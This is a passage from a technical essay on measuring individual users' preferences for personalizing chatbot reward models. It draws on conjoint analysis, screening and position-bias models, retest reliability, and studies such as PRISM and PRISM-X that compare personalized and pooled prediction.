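Reliability didn't fall in the studies with 20 tasks either. Doubling the number of tasks reduced the error by about 30%, roughly as much as doubling the number of respondents would. People also got faster, taking about 12 seconds for each of the last few choices, a third as long as for the first.

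The estimated weights did change, however. Brand was 1.93 times as important as price in the first task but only 0.99 times as important in the tenth. Practice seems to be the reason, because when respondents had already completed another conjoint exercise, the importance of brand relative to price fell by only 5% to 10% between the two halves of the interview, compared with about 25% otherwise. Johnson and Orme couldn't say which answers were right, but they suggest the earliest ones may be better for impulse purchases and the later ones for purchases people think about.

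The reliability measure compares averages from two groups of people, so it doesn't show that individuals answer consistently. It would stay high even if everybody learned to ignore brand at the same rate. The result about 20 tasks probably doesn't apply to text, because 20 choices took these respondents about five minutes, while reading 20 pairs of 300-word answers takes about 50. The change in weights is also a problem for cold start, because a system that personalizes after two or three comparisons relies on the answers least like the rest.

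Analysts can let the weights move during the interview. Liechty, Fong and DeSarbo (2005), in *Dynamic Models Incorporating Individual Heterogeneity*, extended hierarchical Bayes so that weights follow a common trend over time and individuals vary around it. They simulated people rating 27 products under three kinds of change:

- With fatigue, a person's weights scatter more widely around their true values from some point in the second half.
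- With learning, the weights approach their true values, quickly at first and then more slowly.
- With simplification, an attribute suddenly stops mattering. This is most likely to happen to attributes with small weights.

The dynamic models had advantages over static ones on these data, but Liechty and colleagues stress that the questions should be *counterbalanced*, meaning that different people get them in different orders. If everyone answers questions about worked examples first and questions about length last, the analyst can't tell whether people care less about length or have stopped paying attention. Adaptive questions aren't counterbalanced, because their order depends on the person's answers.

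Real people show several of these patterns. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks. People who answered consistently tended to rely increasingly on their most important attribute. Others kept using many attributes but changed the weights from session to session. In three of four tests, a model trained on one session became less accurate over later comparisons for people whose answers and weights were both unstable. Relying more on one attribute could be a sign of tiredness or of a settled opinion. A developer would want to follow the change only if it was a settled opinion, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are usually not enough to tell which it was.

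Old answers become less informative as a user's preferences drift. Suppose a user's weight on length changes by a random amount with variance 0.01 between answers, and a single answer measures it with error variance 4. Even optimal discounting of old answers cannot reduce the error variance below about 0.2, which 20 answers would achieve if the weight were constant. A system that weights a year of comparisons equally will greatly understate its uncertainty.

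Answers from the same session can also share an error. Someone in a hurry may prefer short answers all evening, and asking her more questions that evening won't reveal what she usually likes. Suppose her weight on length varies between sessions with variance 0.3, and the independent errors in 20 answers add 0.2 to the error variance. If all 20 answers come from one session, the total is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If five come from each of four sessions, it is 0.2 + 0.3/4, or about 0.28. Spreading the questions over several days therefore nearly halves the error variance without adding reading time.

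### Attributes that nothing can offset

In an additive model, enough zoom can always make up for too much weight. Some shoppers instead discard every camera that fails some requirement, then compare only the rest. Gilbride and Allenby (2004) modeled this process in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*. In their model, a person has zero probability of choosing an option that fails their screen, and chooses among the remaining options as in a random utility model. Under a *conjunctive* rule an option must meet every requirement, while under a *disjunctive* rule meeting one is enough. The model with conjunctive rules fit their data on camera choices better than the one with disjunctive rules.

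People may screen out options to save effort. *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* builds this idea into a model, which fitted data from a commercial conjoint study better than standard choice models did and about as well as a conjunctive rule. A user reading long responses can save effort in the same way, by skipping the rest of an answer that opens with a refusal.

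Suppose a woman rejects any response that contains a factual error, and otherwise prefers more detail. She makes ten comparisons.

| Comparisons | What the responses are like | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | One is correct, and the other contains an error but has one more unit of detail | The correct one, every time |
| 4 | Both are correct, and one has one more unit of detail | The more detailed one, every time |

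With independent normal priors centred on 0 with variance 1, the most probable weights in an additive model are 1.44 for correctness and 0.28 for detail. The weight for detail is low because her six rejections of the more detailed but faulty responses count partly as evidence that she dislikes detail. The model therefore gives her only a 57% chance of picking the more detailed of two correct responses, although she has done so four times out of four. A screening model would ignore detail in the first six comparisons, because the error alone decided them. From the other four, it would estimate a weight of 1.04 for detail and a 74% chance of her picking the more detailed response.

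The additive model also implies a trade-off that she would never accept. Since 1.44/0.28 is about 5, the model predicts that she will prefer a response with an error to one without if it has more than about five extra units of detail. She has compared few responses like that, so a test on held-out comparisons may not expose the mistake, but a search for high-reward responses could.

An additive model with a very large weight on correctness would reproduce her choices, but the prior prevents such a weight when there are few answers. Ten comparisons are also too few to establish that someone is screening. Someone with an ordinary weight of 2 on correctness picks the correct response five times out of five with probability 0.53, so five consistent choices favour a strict screen by less than two to one. A single choice of a faulty response would rule out a strict screen, even if the user hadn't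 noticed the error. A model for text should allow for such oversights, because a reader has to find errors herself, whereas a camera's specifications are printed next to it. A population prior could supply the proportion of users who screen on each attribute.

Screening also affects which questions to ask. A system that looks for balanced comparisons will pair a much more detailed response that contains an error with a less detailed one that doesn't. A person who screens on errors will reject the first however much she likes detail, so her answer reveals nothing about her taste for it. *Efficient Choice Designs for a Consider-Then-Choose Model* develops questionnaires for people who screen first and then make trade-offs. It may be easier to ask users directly what they never want to see, and then compare only responses that pass. If both responses fail and the interface has no "neither" button,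 the user's choice is probably close to random.

### Other options and the order on the screen

In the logit model, the ratio between a person's probabilities of choosing two options is e^(V_1 − V_2), whatever else is on offer. Shoppers can violate this rule. They may choose a long-zoom camera more often when a camera with the same price and a shorter zoom is added, because the long-zoom camera looks like a bargain by comparison. Marketers call this the *attraction effect*. It contradicts every random utility model in which the added option leaves the utilities of the others unchanged. In such a model, the best option in a larger set is also the best in any smaller set that includes it, so adding an option should only take choices away from the others.

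Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite psychological research to warn that irrelevant alternatives and the order of presentation may influence annotators. Showing only two responses at a time removes the third option, but when each person answers only once, it also loses the information that a third option gives about how much tastes vary. Using that information requires assuming that there are no context effects. If people who are indifferent to worked examples pick the odd one out half the time because it stands out, they will look like a population split between people who strongly like worked examples and people who strongly dislike them. Asking each person several times could separate the two explanations, since people with firm tastes would keep choosing responses with worked examples, or keep avoiding them, whichever kind was the odd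 one out.

Position can influence choices even between two options. An analyst can allow for this with one more number, b:

P(first over second) = σ( b + w · (φ_first − φ_second) )

If b is 0.5, someone who is otherwise indifferent picks the first response 62% of the time. If a test always showed the personalized response first, a system that had learned nothing would win 62% of the time. Random ordering removes this bias on average, but in ten comparisons the longer response may happen to come first seven times. Including b in the model corrects for that. The prior for b can come from all users, and an unusually large value for one user suggests that she is clicking without reading.

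### Giving the same answer twice

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where the same person rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

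They explain that people sometimes have no preference to report, and sometimes form one on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They accept that a random utility model can treat the second case as a weak preference, but object that it doesn't distinguish that case from having no preference, or from choices that follow the wording or order of the options. However, choices may be more stable than ratings. Someone in a generous mood may add 30 points to every response, which would cancel out when two responses are compared.

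In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days to repeat some of their comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They agreed with their earlier choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". These comparisons were easier than average because the researchers had selected pairs of responses that differed substantially.

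The kidney study repeated six comparisons twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the patients involved more trade-offs. These rates aren't directly comparable to the 68% agreement on comparisons of chatbot answers, which measures how often two answers match. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, two of her answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the hardest kidney decisions were about as unstable as the chatbot comparisons.

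Instability sets a ceiling on the accuracy of any model. Let q be the probability that a person gives her more usual answer to a comparison. No model can predict that answer correctly more than a fraction q of the time, even if it knows her weights exactly. As before, two independent answers agree with probability A = q² + (1 − q)². If q is the same for every comparison, then

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

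and 68% agreement implies a ceiling of 80%. But the same agreement would arise if people always gave the same answer to 36% of comparisons and tossed a coin for the other 64%. The ceiling would then be 0.36 + 0.32 = 68%. Every other mixture lies between these two cases, so the ceiling is somewhere from 68% to 80%. (With only 75 comparisons, the agreement itself is uncertain by at least ten percentage points either way. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which presumably counted as a change.)

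A model can thus predict a person's answers better than her own earlier answers do, by averaging out the errors across many of them. The reward model in the same study predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, close to the 73.9% retest figure for strong preferences, but this doesn't show that it has reached the highest possible accuracy.

Unstable answers also make good and bad models look more alike. Suppose a person gives her usual answer with probability q = 0.8 on every question. A model that identifies her usual choice 90% of the time will match 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of her actual answers, while one that identifies it 80% of the time will match 68%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to six. Asking each test question three times and using the majority answer would raise the highest possible match rate from 80% to about 90%, but would triple the number of questions she has to answer.

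For the same reason, some people will look harder to personalize for than they are. In the kidney study, models fitted to each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people with unstable answers and weights than for people who were stable in both. Part of that gap would remain even with a perfect model of each person's preferences, because the unstable group's test answers are unstable too.

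A developer probably can't identify in advance which people will answer inconsistently. In a second data set, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent people were. Repeating comparisons measures inconsistency more directly, but three repeats would use a fifth of a user's fifteen questions. Repeating one or two comparisons for each of many users takes fewer questions from each person and is enough to estimate the average ceiling, but not to judge any one person's consistency.

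## How much individual data improves prediction over a pooled model

A personalized model has to beat a pooled model, which needs no answers from the person whose choices it predicts. That person's own inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be. Individual data can only improve accuracy between the pooled model's level and that limit, and in most tests with real chatbot users they have helped very little.

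### The holdout test and the swap test

Conjoint analysts and developers of reward models can both measure the value of individual data by fitting one model with a person-specific part and one without, then comparing how well they predict choices that weren't used to fit either one. For a fair comparison, the pooled model needs the same training data and features, and it should be the best pooled model available, since a poor one is easy to beat. Comparing personalized responses with a chatbot's default ones, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, isn't enough.

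With chatbot data, the analyst should hold out whole conversations. Comparisons from one conversation share a topic and perhaps a mood, so a model that has seen some of them can predict the others better without learning anything lasting about the person. The test set also has to be large. If two models make different predictions for 10% of comparisons, detecting a difference of one percentage point in their accuracy, at two standard errors, takes about 4,000 comparisons, and more if one person's answers resemble each other.

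A personalized model may also win for reasons that have nothing to do with the user, such as extra parameters or a different training objective. The *swap test* checks for this by giving each user another user's fitted weights. Let v be the variance of a weight across people, and let the *reliability* ρ be the share of that variance that the estimates capture. If the analyst has shrunk the estimates by the right amount, the expected squared errors are

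- (1 − ρ)v with the user's own estimated weight,
- v with the population mean,
- (1 + ρ)v with another user's estimated weight.

If v is 1 and ρ is 0.3, swapping raises the error from 0.7 to 1.3. This increase of 0.6 is twice the difference in error between using the user's own weight and using the population mean, so the swap test can be more sensitive than the comparison with a pooled model. If swapping doesn't change the error, the fitted weights aren't adding any information about the individual.

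Swapping fitted weights between two users may lower accuracy even if they have the same tastes. A programmer's weights, for example, may partly describe what makes a good answer about code, and would then predict a novelist's choices badly. Swapping weights only between users with similar prompts reduces this problem.

### What six conversations reveal about one person

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues ran the holdout test on PRISM. Participants rated up to four answers to the opening prompt of each conversation on a scale from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers and 1,396 people, with a median of six conversations per person. The team computed twelve features of each answer, such as length, use of lists and headings, and use of refusal phrases.

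On average, people rated answers 5.56 points higher for each extra standard deviation of length. To see whether preferences differed between people, the team fitted a model that splits each person's weight on a feature into a stable part and a part that changes from one conversation to the next. The stable part varied significantly between people for five of the twelve features, and it varied most for length.

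The average weight on length was 0.23, on a scale where a person's ratings of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1. The stable part of the weight had a standard deviation of 0.17 across people, so about 9% of people prefer shorter answers if the weights follow a normal distribution. The weight also varied by 0.17 between conversations with the same person, so a person's preference for length in one conversation differed from their usual preference about as much as people differed from each other.

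Measuring these differences in any one person was much harder than showing that they exist. The team randomly split each person's conversations into two halves, estimated the weights from each half, and correlated the two sets of estimates across people. The correlation averaged only 0.021 over the twelve features. The reasons people gave for their choices were far more repeatable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves.

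A low correlation doesn't rule out stable differences. In a simulation of people who varied as much as the fitted model implied, the correlation for length was only 0.044. But the evidence for stable differences depends on that model. A method with weaker assumptions gave an estimate for length too imprecise to exclude zero.

The team then predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher in a held-out conversation. A pooled linear model was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows how accuracy changed when the team either added information about the person or improved the pooled model.

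| Change to the pooled linear model | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add the person's taste for particular language models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add similarity to the person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Add personal feature weights from other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
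| Add stated priorities, combined with the features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a better pooled model with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The better pooled model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and learned directly from pairs of answers. It improved prediction more than eight times as much as the best personal information did. Even the 0.13 gain from written feedback may be partly luck, because the team tried twelve additions and didn't correct the intervals for that. Personal feature weights slightly improved predictions of how high a rating would be, but not of which answer the person would prefer.

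A rough calculation shows why there was so little to gain. Stable differences in the length weight account for 0.17², or about 3%, of the variance in a person's ratings of answers to the same prompt. If predictions and ratings are roughly normal and have a correlation of r, the model orders this fraction of pairs correctly:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The pooled model predicts with 65.8% accuracy, which corresponds to r = 0.48, or about 23% of the variance explained. Knowing exactly how much weight each person puts on length would raise the variance explained to 26% and accuracy to 66.9%, a gain of about one point. Knowing all five weights that vary significantly between people would add about 2.4 points of accuracy if the features were uncorrelated. Most people differ from the average only in how strongly they like something, and these differences rarely change which of two answers a model should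 predict.

### How many conversations would be enough

The Spearman–Brown formula, from the theory of psychological tests, predicts how reliability rises as a test gets longer. If a test has reliability ρ, one that is k times as long has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With about three conversations in each half, the simulated reliability for length was 0.044. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.7, a common minimum for survey scales, would take about 51 times as many conversations, or roughly 150. The formula assumes that each additional conversation is as informative as the first few, that errors in different conversations are independent, and that the person's taste doesn't drift. The last assumption is doubtful over 150 conversations.

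The result also depends heavily on the 0.044, which comes from a simulation. The observed correlation for length was 0.018, which would imply a requirement of about 380 conversations. With about 1,400 people, however, a correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so the observed value is compatible both with a requirement of about 90 conversations and with no stable differences.

A good estimator might need far fewer conversations. The split-half correlation treats everyone's estimates equally, including the very noisy estimates for people who happened to see answers of nearly the same length. Based on the fitted variances, the error variance in measuring a person's length weight from one conversation with typical variation in length is about ten times the stable variance. Reliability after n conversations is then about n/(n + 10), which reaches 0.7 at about 23 conversations.

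The estimate of two dozen conversations may be too optimistic. It implies that five conversations give a reliability of 0.33, and personal length weights that reliable should have raised holdout accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The personal weights in the holdout test didn't raise it at all, although noise in the weights on the other features may have cancelled a gain from length. The PRISM data aren't enough to determine whether the number of conversations needed is closer to two dozen or to 150.

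Designed questions could reduce the number of conversations needed under either calculation. Nobody chose PRISM's answers to reveal a preference for length, and the language models were instructed to keep them short. If a developer doubled the typical difference in length between answers, each comparison would provide about four times as much information about the length weight. In the more optimistic calculation, this would reduce the requirement from 23 conversations to about eight. It can't fall much further, because what a person wants actually changes from one conversation to the next.

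### Asking about priorities and asking about length

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave an attribute high priority in PRISM's opening survey also rewarded it more in their ratings. They first measured seven attributes from the text, using, for example, the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for factual content. With these measures, stated priorities made no detectable difference. An increase of one standard deviation in stated importance raised the weight on the matching feature by an average of 0.09 rating points (standard error 0.08).

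The team also randomly reassigned people's stated priorities to other participants 1,000 times. The correct assignment didn't do reliably better than the random ones (p = 0.17).

Priorities did matter when the team measured attributes by perception, averaging how factual or creative, for example, each language model's answers had seemed to other participants. People who gave an attribute high priority gave higher ratings to answers from models perceived as strong in it, by 0.93 points per standard deviation of importance (standard error 0.23). Pairing each priority with the wrong attribute removed the effect. So people's stated priorities do reflect their tastes, and the text features were probably poor measures of what people had in mind. But adding the perceived attributes and priorities changed holdout accuracy by only 0.02 points.

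Specific requests were more informative about specific features. Participants commented after each conversation, and the team searched the comments for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The effect was 0.78 rating points per standard deviation of the request measure, or 0.68 when the team used only earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about this weight.

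The search found unprompted requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer or more detailed answers from 24%. It missed about four in five of the requests a human reader would have found, so a better search might make the comments more useful. A developer who wants to know how long a user's answers should be could ask her about length, which would probably be more informative than asking how much she values helpfulness.

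### Two years later, with the same people

Chen and her co-authors predicted existing ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether people prefer the responses of a model trained on their own data. They brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study and had each of them talk to four models side by side without knowing which was which.

The first model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with no further training. The second was the same model after DPO on all users' PRISM ratings. The third was a personalized version of the second that gave each user a learned embedding, a weighted sum of shared components like those in the factor models described earlier. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt.

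| Model | Favourite first response | Rating after the conversation, relative to the untrained model | Weekly price people said they would pay, relative to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized training | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| No further training | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training alone produced three quarters of the personalized model's advantage in ratings. Personal embeddings added a statistically significant 1.46 points on a 100-point scale. When people picked either the pooled or the personalized model's response as their favourite first response, they picked the personalized one 53% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. After whole conversations, the two models didn't differ significantly in how often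 people ranked them first.

Changing tastes might partly explain the small gain, but 92% of participants agreed that the description of an ideal AI they wrote in 2023 still reflected what they wanted. A pooled model may also capture some personal tastes indirectly, because people who ask similar questions may want similar answers, and the model can learn what suits each kind of prompt. If so, the comparison with a pooled model understates how much people differ, but it still correctly measures how much the embeddings improve prediction.

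Some of the 1.46 points may come from the personalized model's different training objective. Testing a fifth model with other participants' embeddings would have shown how much. The poor result for descriptions in the prompt may not apply to leading models, because Kirk and colleagues used small open models and simple prompts. Much of the penalty came from shorter responses.

### When swapping users changes nothing

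*Rethinking Personalized Generation* includes a swap test. In one of its tasks, a language model writes 64 explanations of why a product or place suits a particular user, and a ranking method has to select the one closest to what that user wrote. ROUGE-L measures closeness by scoring the overlap between two word sequences from 0 to 1. The ranking methods included PAL, LoRe, variational preference learning and the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, each fitted to data from up to eight of the user's earlier interactions.

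Giving each user another user's fitted parameters changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.0008 for every trained method. On Amazon reviews, these methods scored from 0.250 to 0.269, a spread more than 20 times as large as the effect of swapping. The differences between methods therefore came from something other than how much they had learned about each user, perhaps from how well they recognized a typical user's writing.

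Personal weights could add little on this task because the language model wrote all 64 candidates with a summary of the user in its prompt, so they were already somewhat personalized. The labels also came from ROUGE-L rather than from people's choices. The same methods might well pass a swap test if the candidates weren't written for a particular user and users disagreed about them.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) measures how much accuracy a reward model can gain from knowing what a user wants. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them, and human annotators rated both highly for general quality. Gemini-3-Flash was also the best of the reward models given only the question and the two answers, but it chose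 the answer that covered the user's points at most 75.9% of the time in any of the three subject areas. When it was also given the user's list, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

Information about the user therefore raised accuracy by more than 20 points, but that information was written out and specific to one question. Recovering it from the user's history was much harder. Adding raw histories to the prompts of general reward models lowered their accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained reward models with summaries of users' histories, the results depended on the method and the underlying model. On lifestyle questions, summaries raised the accuracy of variational preference learning from 67.3% to 70.5% with an 8-billion-parameter model, but lowered that of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 3 billion parameters from 71.2% to 68.6%. Because the benchmark has only one question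 per user, it can't test whether a method learns weights that carry over from one question to the next.

Pairwise accuracy on the benchmark also only weakly predicted how well a reward model selected responses. Ma and her co-authors had six reward models each select the best of 16 responses, and a language model judged the selected responses against the users' lists. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the selected responses was only 0.26, and the least accurate model, at about 54%, selected the second-best responses. Developers therefore need to check both holdout accuracy and the responses that users will receive.

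### Why simulated users are easier to personalize for

Much larger gains are common in experiments with simulated users. *When Personalization Meets Reality* compares methods on three data sets, and the results vary widely. The table shows the accuracy of a pooled reward model, the accuracy of the best personalized model with the most training data, and the share of comparisons on which at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority.

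| Data | Users | Strong disagreement | Pooled | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Five real annotators | 27% | 64% | 68% |
| PersonalLLM | Eight simulated users | 16% | 74% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS | Six simulated users with opposed preferences | 98% | 49% | 86% |

Users in P-SOUPS have opposite preferences by design, such as for expert or simple answers. A pooled model can't do better than guessing because almost every comparison divides the users. The five Reddit annotators were the most prolific in their data set. Each supplied thousands of comparisons, far more than any chatbot user would, yet personalization gained only four points. Training a separate reward model for each annotator gave 62%, which was worse than pooling.

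Differences in disagreement can't explain everything, since strong disagreement was less common in PersonalLLM than among the Reddit annotators. Noise also matters, and PersonalLLM's simulated users always give the same answer to the same comparison. In PRISM, by contrast, the pooled model explained about 23% of the variance in ratings, and the five stable personal weights explained another 7%. The other 70% came from unmeasured attributes, tastes that changed between conversations, and random error.

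Suppose simulated users had the same average tastes and the same stable differences, but without the other 70% of the variance. A pooled model would explain 23/30 of the remaining variance and reach 84% accuracy, while a model that knew each user's weights would always be right. Knowing those weights would therefore add 16 points of accuracy, compared with 2.4 among noisy users. A personalized method can thus improve accuracy a lot in simulation but very little in use, even if the simulated users differ from each other as much as real ones do.

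Noise-free users also reveal their weights after fewer answers. With 30 comparisons from each new PersonalLLM user, the best method in *When Personalization Meets Reality* scored 83%, compared with 74% for the pooled model and 85% for reward models trained on all of a user's data. On PRISM, most of the methods described earlier, including PLUS and SynthesizeMe, gained less than two points over a pooled model for new users, and some did worse than one. (LoRe is the exception.)

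Simulating people with a language model reproduces their average preferences much better than their individual ones. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant, using that person's demographics and written descriptions. The average popularity of the four models among simulated participants correlated with the real results at 0.98 or higher. But when given a participant's actual conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

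When the simulated participants held their own conversations, they matched the real person's favourite 32% of the time. They also ranked the first-listed model top in 45% of trials and the last-listed model top in 7%, while real people showed only a slight preference for one position. Such simulations may be adequate for comparing pooled models, but they are a poor test of personalization, which depends on the individual differences they get wrong.

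### Individual and pooled predictions in marketing

Data from marketing research suggest that real people's choices can be easier to personalize for than PRISM's ratings. In the credit card data that Arcanjo and colleagues analyzed, hierarchical Bayes was 74.5% accurate before a customer's first choice, which serves as a pooled baseline. With eleven choices from each customer, its accuracy rose to 77.9%.

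The credit card customers' preferences didn't vary much more, relative to the average, than those of PRISM's participants. A low annual fee was worth 4.0 units of utility on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 across people. For length in PRISM, the average is 0.23 and the standard deviation is 0.17. But the credit card choices were much less noisy than PRISM's. In a logit model, the random error in the difference between two options has a standard deviation of 1.8, and the average value of a low fee was more than twice that. Customers could also read the two attributes in each question at a glance.

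This is still a prediction of survey answers. The field studies of laptop bags, smartwatches and wine involved real products, but they compared kinds of survey or question, so they can't show how much individual weights improved on a pooled model. Marketers also need less individual accuracy when they forecast market shares, because overestimating one person's taste for a product can cancel out underestimating another's. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so an error about that person's tastes affects the answer they get.
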